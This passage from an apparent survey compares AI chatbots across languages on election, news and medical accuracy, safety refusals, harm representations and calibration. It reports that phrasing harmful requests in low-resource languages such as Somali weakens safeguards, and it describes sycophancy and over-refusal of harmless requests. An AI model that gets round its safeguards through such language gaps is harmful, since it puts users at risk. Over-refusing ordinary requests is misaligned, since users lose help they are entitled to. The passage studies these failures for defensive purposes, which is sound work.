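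The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and they endorsed it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of these claims are famous, and journalists have debunked many of them at length, so the models had plenty of material to draw on. They did worse on vaguer concerns. For example, only Grok refuted a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Spanish speakers also got less help checking what they read, since one in six Spanish answers to the leading questions had no links, compared with 3% of English answers. A language model graded this part of the test, and people checked 5% of its grades.

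The researchers accessed five of the six models through programming interfaces (APIs). The apps that voters use may add instructions or safeguards for election questions, which could change the answers. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports interim results from a second audit, which covered seven named products, including Google's AI search summaries. From September, the audit included Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of attempts to get voting information ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

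A refusal is less dangerous than a wrong deadline, but the voter still has to look elsewhere. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. In the October sample, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT to one in ten.

Chatbots seem to have been less accurate in Spanish than in English before the last presidential election too, though the evidence is limited. In a test reported by Fortune (2024), more than half of the Spanish answers to election questions contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The test covered only 250 answers across both languages, according to *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* by Proof News, one of the organisations that ran it, so the gap of about ten points could be due to chance.

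### News answers in 14 languages

The largest audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers far more languages but provides much less evidence about the differences between them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster told the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible.

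Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers) and included missing links and links that did not support the claim. Problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%) were the next most common.

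The EBU wrote in its summary that chatbots misrepresent news "no matter which language, territory, or AI platform is tested". The journalists did find serious problems in every language, but not equally often. Across 23 sets of answers, each from one broadcaster in one language, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%. The share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%.

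Each set contained only about 120 answers, so even if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, chance would typically have put about 18 points between the best set and the worst. The actual difference was 41 points, so chance doesn't explain all of it, but the cause may not be language. Different journalists graded each set, and some may have been stricter despite shared instructions. The broadcasters' websites also differ in size and in how easily a chatbot can search them.

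The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages, so the results don't show whether chatbots handle news better in English. In the BBC's own set of English answers, which included some extra questions, 37% had a significant problem.

English answers were significantly more likely to contain a link, a comparison that depends less on the graders because a program can detect links. The Georgian broadcaster GPB complained that the chatbots mostly relied on English-language summaries, even though it had told them to use its site.

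The answers also differed in which facts they included. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT about the trade war in French and was told that it mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch and was told that the main target was the European Union. The two chatbots were instructed to use different news sources, so language may not have caused the difference.

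The EBU seems not to have published a later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still gave the figures from October 2025. Those figures describe chatbots from May and June 2025, and such figures go out of date quickly. The BBC had run a similar test shortly before, and the share of answers about its news with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the EBU's.

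Rankings of chatbots change as well. Gemini came last in the EBU study, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing. That was twice the rate of the next-worst chatbot. By February 2026 a newer Gemini model led a test of news questions that counted only correct answers. The two tests measured different things, so comparing them can't show how much Gemini had improved.

### What a web search adds

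That later test gives better evidence about language. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, used six regional services of BBC News, whose local journalists write their own stories instead of translating English ones. On each of 14 days, a model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service from that day's articles. Six models with web search had to answer them. Each question had five options, so guessing would earn 20%. Accuracy in %:

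| | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
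| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

Average accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of English, and the two most accurate models did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English. These results are a counterexample to a general English advantage. But all six models did worst in Hindi, and Gemini 3 Flash got 10% of the Hindi questions wrong, about three times its error rate in English.

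The questions were different in each language, so part of the Hindi gap comes from the subjects in the news. BBC Hindi carries more stories about local affairs, transport and education, and the models were less accurate on those subjects in every language. But when Suzgun and colleagues compared only questions about education, accuracy was still lower in Hindi than in the other languages.

The researchers also ran the test with web search switched off. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 31 points on the English questions but by only 15 on the Hindi ones. Subtracting these drops from its scores in the table gives about 58% in English and 60% in Hindi. GPT-5 therefore did about equally well in both languages without search, and the 13-point gap appeared only when it could search.

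Suzgun and colleagues had three models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of cases the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. The sorting is approximate, since all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors, but it shows that chatbots usually read a page correctly once they have it, as they did in *ECLeKTic* when Goldman and colleagues supplied the Wikipedia article.

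One Hindi question was based on an article that put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. The model instead used English shipping reports, which put it at 10 to 12%. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and The Guardian together received more than twice as many citations as the most cited Russian outlet, yet accuracy in Russian was high. Relying on English sources therefore reduces accuracy mainly when they lack the local detail or report it differently.

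An answer that doesn't match the BBC article can still be true. The two figures for Indian sailors may count different groups or come from different years. The test measures whether a chatbot finds what the local article reported. That is what someone asking about the article wants, but it is a narrower test than checking whether the answer is true.

The model's preferences probably don't explain why English sources turn up so often. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), researchers gave models documents in several languages and checked which ones they cited correctly. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, the models did best when the correct document was in the language of the question and the rest were in English. Ki and colleagues likewise found that when two articles conflict, answers tend to follow the one in the user's language. If models favour Hindi pages when they have them,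 the shortage of Hindi citations probably arises earlier, in the search. There may be few suitable Hindi pages, the search engine may rank them low, or the model may have phrased its query badly. Suzgun and colleagues could not inspect the search systems to tell which.

The study's set-up may have made the problem worse, because all the questions came from computers in the United States and search engines adjust their results to the user's location. The same question asked from Delhi might bring up more Hindi pages. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, so part of the difference between products may reflect which companies respect such restrictions.

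The high scores also depend on the multiple-choice format. On one day in April 2026 the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 87% with options and about 71% without, and people who type questions into a chatbot don't usually supply options.

In the election test, answers without links were much worse than the rest, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of them were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. Searching might not have fixed them, because a model may skip the search on particular kinds of question. The models chose similar types of sources in both languages, so worse kinds of websites can't explain the Spanish gap.

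Searching the web can narrow or widen the gap between languages. It supplies facts that a model never learned or can't recall in the user's language, and it works about as well for Russian or Turkish news as for English. When a language has few good pages, or the search engine doesn't find them, the user gets outdated rules, figures from another country or no source. Search can also bring in pages from state-controlled media, which also influence models through their training data.

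### Medical answers in nine languages

Health questions carry more risk, because an answer can be factually correct and still leave out a warning. *Better to Ask in English* (2023), one of the first studies to compare languages, introduced a method called XLingEval. It tested whether models answered health questions correctly in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, whether their answers stayed consistent when a question was repeated, and whether they could tell true statements from false ones. The models did better in English, but they are now several generations old.

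*HealMed* (2026), by the HealMed Research Team, tests newer models on 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. Some items are multiple-choice exam questions, and in others the model decides whether one medical statement follows from another. The rest are open questions that the model answers in its own words. A judge model scored each of these answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including completeness, agreement with medical consensus and safety.

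The exam-style results covered 14 models and the written answers ten:

| | Exam-style accuracy compared with English (points) | Written answers averaging below 3 out of 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3 |
| Thai | −5.9 | 22.8 |
| Swahili | −15.4 | 47.2 |
| Zulu | −28.9 | 59.7 |

Scores in German, Spanish and Portuguese were within 4 points of English on the exam-style items. Wrong or unclear medical terminology was the most common fault in the written answers in Swahili (50% of answers) and Zulu (64%). Many answers were also badly written, and 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Safety problems were less common but still serious, with 17% of Swahili answers and 23% of Zulu answers scoring 2 or lower for safety.

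These averages make the leading chatbots look worse than they are, because eight of the ten models that wrote answers were open models, some old or small. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six higher-resource languages and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu together. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both groups. On the exam-style items, the five commercial models scored 79 to 84% in the three lower-resource languages, each at most 5.5 points below its own average in the other six. No other model averaged more than 60% in those three languages.

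The three models specialised for medicine still lost 14 to 21 points in the lower-resource languages. A hospital that chose one of them for its English scores could give its Zulu-speaking patients much worse information than an ordinary commercial chatbot would.

The good results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini in written answers depend on the judge model, which may miss errors in Zulu. In *HealMed*, five open models scored lower in 18 of 24 comparisons when the researchers replaced the raw machine translations with the experts' versions. The judge may have favoured the literal wording of machine translation over the way doctors write. The effect was small, at most 0.15 points on the five-point scale, but the same preference could lead a judge to overrate stilted answers. On the exam-style items, the experts' corrections changed Zulu scores by an average of 5.8 points, as much as the largest gap among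 the commercial models.

Overall scores can also hide which part of an answer changed. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Baris Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese into parts and compares these between pairs of languages. This can reveal, for example, that two answers recommend the same treatment but differ on its risks.

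*HealMed* tested models rather than finished products, where a web search could supply better terminology and local advice. How much a search is likely to help depends on the product. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked several products three questions about mental health in seven languages and counted the sources they cited. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and none in 33% of its Twi answers. The problem extended beyond low-resource languages. ChatGPT gave no sources in 23% of its Japanese answers, and Google's AI search summaries gave none in 30% of their Hindi ones. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, so the other products' failures were not simply due to a lack of pages to cite.

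Few of the sources were local. In Japanese and Spanish, 38% of citations led to sites with a national web address, such as one ending in .jp, compared with 3.3% in Twi and Nepali. When the researchers also counted pages in the user's language on other sites, the share of suitable citations for Twi rose from 2.5% to 37.6%. Users can read these pages, but a helpline or clinic listed on a foreign site may not help someone in Ghana. Spanish questions often led to Spanish pages on US government sites, which are less useful to a patient in Peru than to one in Texas.

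## Harmful requests in languages with little training data

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, traces concern about harmful requests in these languages to 2023, when researchers found that translation into them weakened GPT-4's safeguards. Newer studies give models plainly worded harmful requests in several languages and compare the responses. They show that small open models refuse much less often in some languages than in others, but that when a model doesn't refuse, its response is often nonsense rather than a dangerous answer.

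### Four small models in Somali

Somali has 15 to 20 million native speakers but little digital text. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four open models from 2024, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer or in a cheap app. Dahir took 100 harmful requests from two standard English safety tests and translated them into Somali himself. The requests cover seven areas, including fraud, hate speech, self-harm, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Each model received every request undisguised, once in English and once in Somali, with an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.

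A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the 800 responses into three classes. A response counted as refused if the model declined or only gave a warning, and as complied if it contained anything of substance that served the request, even after a warning. Nonsense, off-topic text and answers in an unrelated language counted as unclear. Number of responses out of 100:

| | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
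|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The gap in refusal rates between English and Somali ranges from 40 percentage points for Gemma to 93 for Llama. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Llama refused 93 of the requests only in English and none only in Somali.

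Across all four models, refusals fell from 379 of 400 responses in English to 97 in Somali, but compliant answers rose only from 21 to 30. The other 273 Somali responses were unclear. Aya complied less often in Somali than in English. Dahir read the 30 compliant Somali answers and found that only nine were coherent passages written mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, the model that refused most often in Somali. A model may need to know a language fairly well before its failures to refuse become dangerous.

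Dahir gave the models 50 harmless requests to test their general ability in Somali. Gemma answered 32% helpfully, and no other model exceeded 2%. Much of the refusal gap therefore reflects the models' inability to write a sensible answer in Somali. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. The two figures come from different graders, since Dahir labelled the harmless set himself, but so large a difference still suggests that Aya's refusals in Somali had little to do with harm.

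Some features of the test may have widened the gap. The English requests are public and may have been in the models' training data, but the Somali versions almost certainly were not. Three of the models ran in compressed form, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English. The instruction to be harmless was in English even when the requests were in Somali. These features are unlikely to account for a gap of 93 points, but a new set of requests might produce a smaller one.

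### Refusal rates in other languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three of the same models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. The high-resource group has more than 1% each, and the low-resource group (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) less than 0.1%. Refusals of harmful requests, in %:

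| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

The seven languages between these groups, which include Arabic, Hindi and Korean, had an average refusal rate of 78.9%. That is 9 points below the top group's average and 35 points above the bottom group's.

Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages. But their judge model recorded only whether each response was a refusal, so many of the other responses may have been nonsense of the kind Dahir found from the same three models. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, but this doesn't show whether their responses to harmful requests made sense, because a nonsensical reply to a harmless request isn't a refusal either.

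*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller differences. In 2025, official AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two larger open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with about 700 prompts in each of ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili. People who knew the language judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. For both models, results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Mandarin and Japanese also scored lower than English, so the difference was not limited to languages with little training data.

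This result is compatible with the Somali one, because the models were larger, most of the languages have more text than Somali, and a response can be acceptable without being a refusal. More than a third of the prompts were also deliberate attempts to get a model to break its instructions. Both models handled those worst, so the overall figures are a weaker guide to how they handle plainly worded requests. The institutes analysed a single run, had few annotators for most languages, and describe their findings as indicative.

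Their annotators also noticed that some responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct no, which Vij and colleagues attributed to politeness in those cultures. A refusal rate based on opening words would therefore count some harmful responses as refusals and miss some indirect refusals.

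### Answers that should have objected

Sometimes the right response to a harmful question is to answer it and reject its premise. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested this in *Lost in Translation* (2026). In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about the war and antisemitism, each ten times in English and ten times in Persian. They report 800 responses, although this design would produce only 640.

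All four chatbots named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. Asked in English whether Donald Trump was acting as a "puppet for the Jews", Grok replied that there was no credible evidence for this and that the phrase echoed a conspiracy theory. One of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". Gemini identified "Jewlike" as an antisemitic term in English, but in Persian it usually analysed national interests without first identifying the term as antisemitic. The Persian equivalent is a common insult, and ADL suggests that Persian texts use it far more often than they criticise it, and that models therefore learn to do the same.

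ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. In Persian, Gemini described American involvement in the war as a possibility when it had already begun.

The report, published in July 2026, gives examples rather than rates. Its researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, which may have softened the wording, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. ADL acknowledges that it judged the answers in both languages by a Western understanding of antisemitism. Persian speakers might dispute some of those judgements, but the missing links and the outdated account of the war are failings by any standard.

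A larger study found a similar weakness in open models. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured how readily six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters agree with a user in 38 languages. For each prompt, they wrote one reply that accepted the user's premise and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which the model rated more probable. In five languages that are almost absent from post-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the models favored the agreeing reply 11 to 36 points more often than in high-resource languages.

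The models were no more careful about dangerous subjects. For Qwen 2.5, the difference between those two groups of languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics such as technology and 19.8 on subjects such as drugs and illegal activities. The models chose between two replies instead of writing their own, so nonsensical output could not distort the result. But a model that understands neither reply would pick the agreeable one about half the time, so part of the increase may be guesswork. Guesswork is a less likely explanation where models chose agreement more than 70% of the time, as several did on dangerous subjects in the five least-represented languages.

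A harmless question can also get a dangerous answer. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. The model should have warned that the products were toxic, so a test of whether it refuses requests would have missed the error.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it didn't detect the harm, or because detecting the harm didn't lead to a refusal. The response can look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the model's internal representations, as they have for facts that a model can't produce in some languages.

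Aziz and colleagues averaged a model's representations of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the corresponding average for harmless requests. They scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction, *v*, from harmless to harmful. The harm score of a new request is *h* · *v*, where *h* is the request's representation, so a higher score means that the model represents the request more like the harmful examples. They then measured how well the score separated harmful from harmless requests in each language, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including those in which the models seldom refused.

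The scores were lower overall in low-resource languages, however. Invented numbers show why that matters, if the model tends to refuse requests that score above 5:

| | Typical harmful request | Typical harmless request | Refuses the harmful request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Khmer | 4 | −1 | No |

The harmful request stands out clearly in both languages, but in Khmer its score is too low to lead to a refusal. The model refused more harmful requests when the researchers added more of the direction to its representations as it ran. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition. The model still did not refuse some requests, so low scores are only part of the explanation. The score may reflect the subject of a request, such as weapons, as well as whether the request is harmful.

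### A weak English signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, paint a bleaker picture. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then rewrote each one to suit local life and ways of speaking. The researchers ran these through models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English (*r*ₑ) and in each African language (*r*ₐ). The share of the English signal that the other language retains is:

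retained share = (*r*ₐ · *r*ₑ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ) × 100

The result is 100% if the two differences are identical and 0% if they have nothing in common. It is negative if, measured along the English direction, harmful requests in the African language look less harmful on average than harmless ones. With the literal translations, the retained share at a middle layer was (in %):

| | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
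|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve pairings retain less than 10%, and half are negative. The exception is Llama in Swahili, where the other two models retain nothing. Results on the locally adapted questions were similarly low, with the same exception, so the language seems to matter more than whether the wording is American or Ghanaian.

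The researchers calculated these figures from the models' representations and did not have the models answer, so a retained share of 5% doesn't mean that a model refuses 5% as often as in English. They suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that the literal and adapted questions had very similar representations. This is weak support, since a model that encoded only a question's topic could also represent both versions similarly.

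### What the two studies imply for a remedy

Both studies find that the signal associated with refusal in English is weaker in low-resource languages, and that the failure occurs after the model represents a request but before it refuses. A language that retains only a small share of this signal could still show the good separation between harmful and harmless requests that Aziz and colleagues report. If scores in that language vary little, a small difference between the two kinds of request is enough to tell them apart.

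The negative shares are harder to reconcile. In Amharic, for instance, harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones for both Llama and Qwen in one study, but higher, as expected, in the other. The studies used different requests and layers. Aziz and colleagues also derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone, which may help it carry over better between languages.

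The disagreement matters because the two results imply different fixes. If the signal is present but too low, developers can adjust the threshold at which it triggers a refusal. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' representations in high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. As the model runs, their method uses the classifier's output to adjust the signal so that the model refuses flagged requests and answers the rest. The method requires access to the model's internals but no retraining.

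The measure of success was the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. In the low-resource languages, this difference was about 34 points (43.9 − 9.8) before the repair and 54.5 after it. Two earlier methods scored 33.6 and 6.8, no better than the unmodified models. The repair improves the models but leaves them far from the ideal score of 100.

If most languages retain almost none of the English signal, as Oppong and colleagues found, there is little to adjust, and developers would have to teach refusal in each language with new examples. Such examples are scarce. Lemofouet and colleagues list the lack of native speakers' judgements of answers and the unequal amounts of pre-training text among the causes of the gap. The number needed may be manageable, since one study in their review found that 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked at least as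 well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Results from Shah and colleagues also suggest that training aimed at particular languages works. Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M agreed with users about as often in low-resource languages such as Hindi and Tamil as in high-resource ones, but much more often in Khmer, Lao and the other low-resource languages for which they had little or no such training. None of these fixes would help Somali users much if the model also can't answer harmless questions in Somali.

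### Refusing harmless requests

A test of refusals needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The AdaSteer method got the poor score of 6.8 above because it made the models refuse too many harmless requests.

Excessive refusal and missed harm can affect the same language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open automatic filters for harmful messages in eleven languages. The filters ranged from a list of keywords to two recent guard models, which are language models trained to screen messages. Some of the test messages were harmless but shared words with hateful ones, such as a swear word used for emphasis. In 51 of 55 combinations of filter and language, the filter was worse than an individual native speaker at telling these harmless messages from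 hateful ones.

One system wrongly flagged more harmless messages, and missed more harmful ones, in one language than in any other. Changing its strictness can't fix both errors, because a stricter setting silences more ordinary speech and a looser one lets more abuse through. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues warn against reporting only wrongly flagged messages, because a system that barely works in a language may flag very little and so appear to treat its speakers fairly.

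### Can a judge model grade the responses?

Most of these studies rely on a judge model, which has to recognise harm in the same languages as the models under test. Dahir checked a sample of 74 of the judge's labels and agreed with all of them, but this is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. He could see the judge's label and reasons as he worked, and he had translated the requests himself. Nearly all the sampled responses were also easy to classify: 41 were refusals, mostly in standard phrases, and 27 were obvious nonsense. Only six were compliant answers, where mistakes would matter most. The judge's safety training also stopped it from classifying 34 of the 800 responses, 22 of them to Somali requests, and Dahir had to label those by hand.

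In the study by Aziz and colleagues, people agreed with the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 92.5% of 600 responses. When the judge was wrong, it more often labelled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse. Such errors make the gap in refusal rates between languages look smaller, even if the judge makes them at the same rate in both languages. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Khmer, and the judge mistakes a tenth of the other responses for refusals. The measured rates would be 91% and 46%, which shrinks the gap from 50 points to 45.

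The national institutes had both people and a judge model grade all the responses. Vij and colleagues conclude that the judge is useful for a first pass but that people still need to review subtle cases, such as a warning followed by partial instructions. Sabadin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 28 languages in which judge models had difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as veiled insults. Human grading is also fallible, since some of the institutes' annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

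### What the leading companies' tests cover

The models behind the main chatbots respond safely far more often than the small open ones, at least in the languages their makers test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. A response counts as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm, whether or not it is a refusal. Anthropic tested the models on their own and with the system prompt of its chatbot claude.ai, the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation. Results in %:

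| | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |

Anthropic grades strictly, and many of Fable 5.1's failures were responses about illegal drugs that declined the request but went on to give practical details meant to reduce the harm. The tests also leave out other safeguards that the company applies in use, such as automatic monitoring. Excessive refusal is now very rare in these languages. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused about one in 300 harmless requests.

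Each figure pools all seven languages, so a low rate in one of them might not show. If every language had the same number of requests and all of Fable 5.1's failures on claude.ai were in one language, its rate in that language would still be 96.7% (100 − 7 × 0.47), which rules out a large gap among the seven there. Without a system prompt, the rate in one language could be as low as 62.7% (100 − 7 × 5.33). Nothing suggests that the failures are so concentrated, but the pooled figure doesn't rule it out. This matters to companies that build products on the model, because they write their own system prompts.

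All seven languages are widely spoken and belong to the upper two of the three groups used by Aziz and colleagues. In their small models, most of the fall in refusals occurred in the lowest group, so a test limited to these seven languages would have missed most of it. Claude may do much better, as its exam scores in Igbo and Yoruba show that recent versions understand such languages well. But if a model that writes good Igbo failed to refuse a harmful request, its answer would be usable, whereas the small models produced nonsense in Somali. Anthropic's pooled scores give no evidence either way about Igbo, Somali or Khmer.

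Suitable tests for smaller languages are only beginning to appear. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents the first test for Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The test has 2,951 short prompts in 11 categories. They were written in Albanian instead of translated, and many take the point of view of a young or vulnerable user. The test covers only standard written Albanian, not dialect or slang. Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions.

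## Confidence, agreement and other signs a user can go by

Most users see one answer in one language and have to decide whether to trust it. They can go by how confident it sounds, ask the model how sure it is, ask again in another language, or look up the model's test scores. These signs help only if they reflect how often the model is right on that kind of question in the user's language.

### How well confidence matches accuracy

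A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Suppose an invented model gives 200 answers in each of two languages:

| Confidence | Answers in each language | Correct in English | Correct in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 65 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 |

The English confidence matches the accuracy exactly. The Thai confidence is 25 points too high in the first row and 15 in the second. Researchers average these differences, weighted by the number of answers, to get the calibration error, which is 0 in English and 20 points in Thai. The Thai confidence is still somewhat informative, because the model is right more often when it is more confident. Researchers measure this with a ranking score, which is how often a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Random confidence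 would score 50%.

GPT-3.5 was worse calibrated in other languages than in English. For *MlingConf*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked it questions about trivia, mathematics, common sense and science in five languages. They measured its confidence from the probabilities of the words it wrote, by asking it whether its answer was true, and by asking it to state its confidence as a number. The average calibration error was 23 points in English, about 30 in Chinese, French and Japanese, and 41 in Thai. But the score for how well its confidence ranked its answers was between 68% and 71% in all five languages. A Thai user could therefore have learned something by comparing GPT-3.5's confidence in two answers, but shouldn't have read either figure as the probability that the answer was right.

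Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested newer models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used professional translations of the MMLU exam into 14 languages and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Results for five of the families:

| | Calibration error, English (points) | Calibration error, other languages (points) | Ranking score, English (%) | Ranking score, other languages (%) |
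|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

The ranking score was lower outside English in all eight families, and calibration was worse in all but Olmo 3, which was poorly calibrated in every language. The calibration gap between English and other languages was only 1.6 points for Qwen3, compared with 5.5 for the previous version, Qwen2.5. Their developer, Alibaba, trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and Qwen2.5 on text in 29. Qwen3 also had twice as much training text, so the number of languages may not be the whole reason for its smaller gap.

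Users can't correct for poor calibration by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's confidence, because some models are overconfident and others underconfident. Averaged over all the languages, Aya's confidence was 77% and its accuracy 49%, while Llama 3's confidence was 36% and its accuracy 43%.

A model's confidence can also be uninformative even when its calibration error is small. Outside English, Llama 3 had its smallest error in Yoruba (8.2 points), but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guesses every answer with about 25% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

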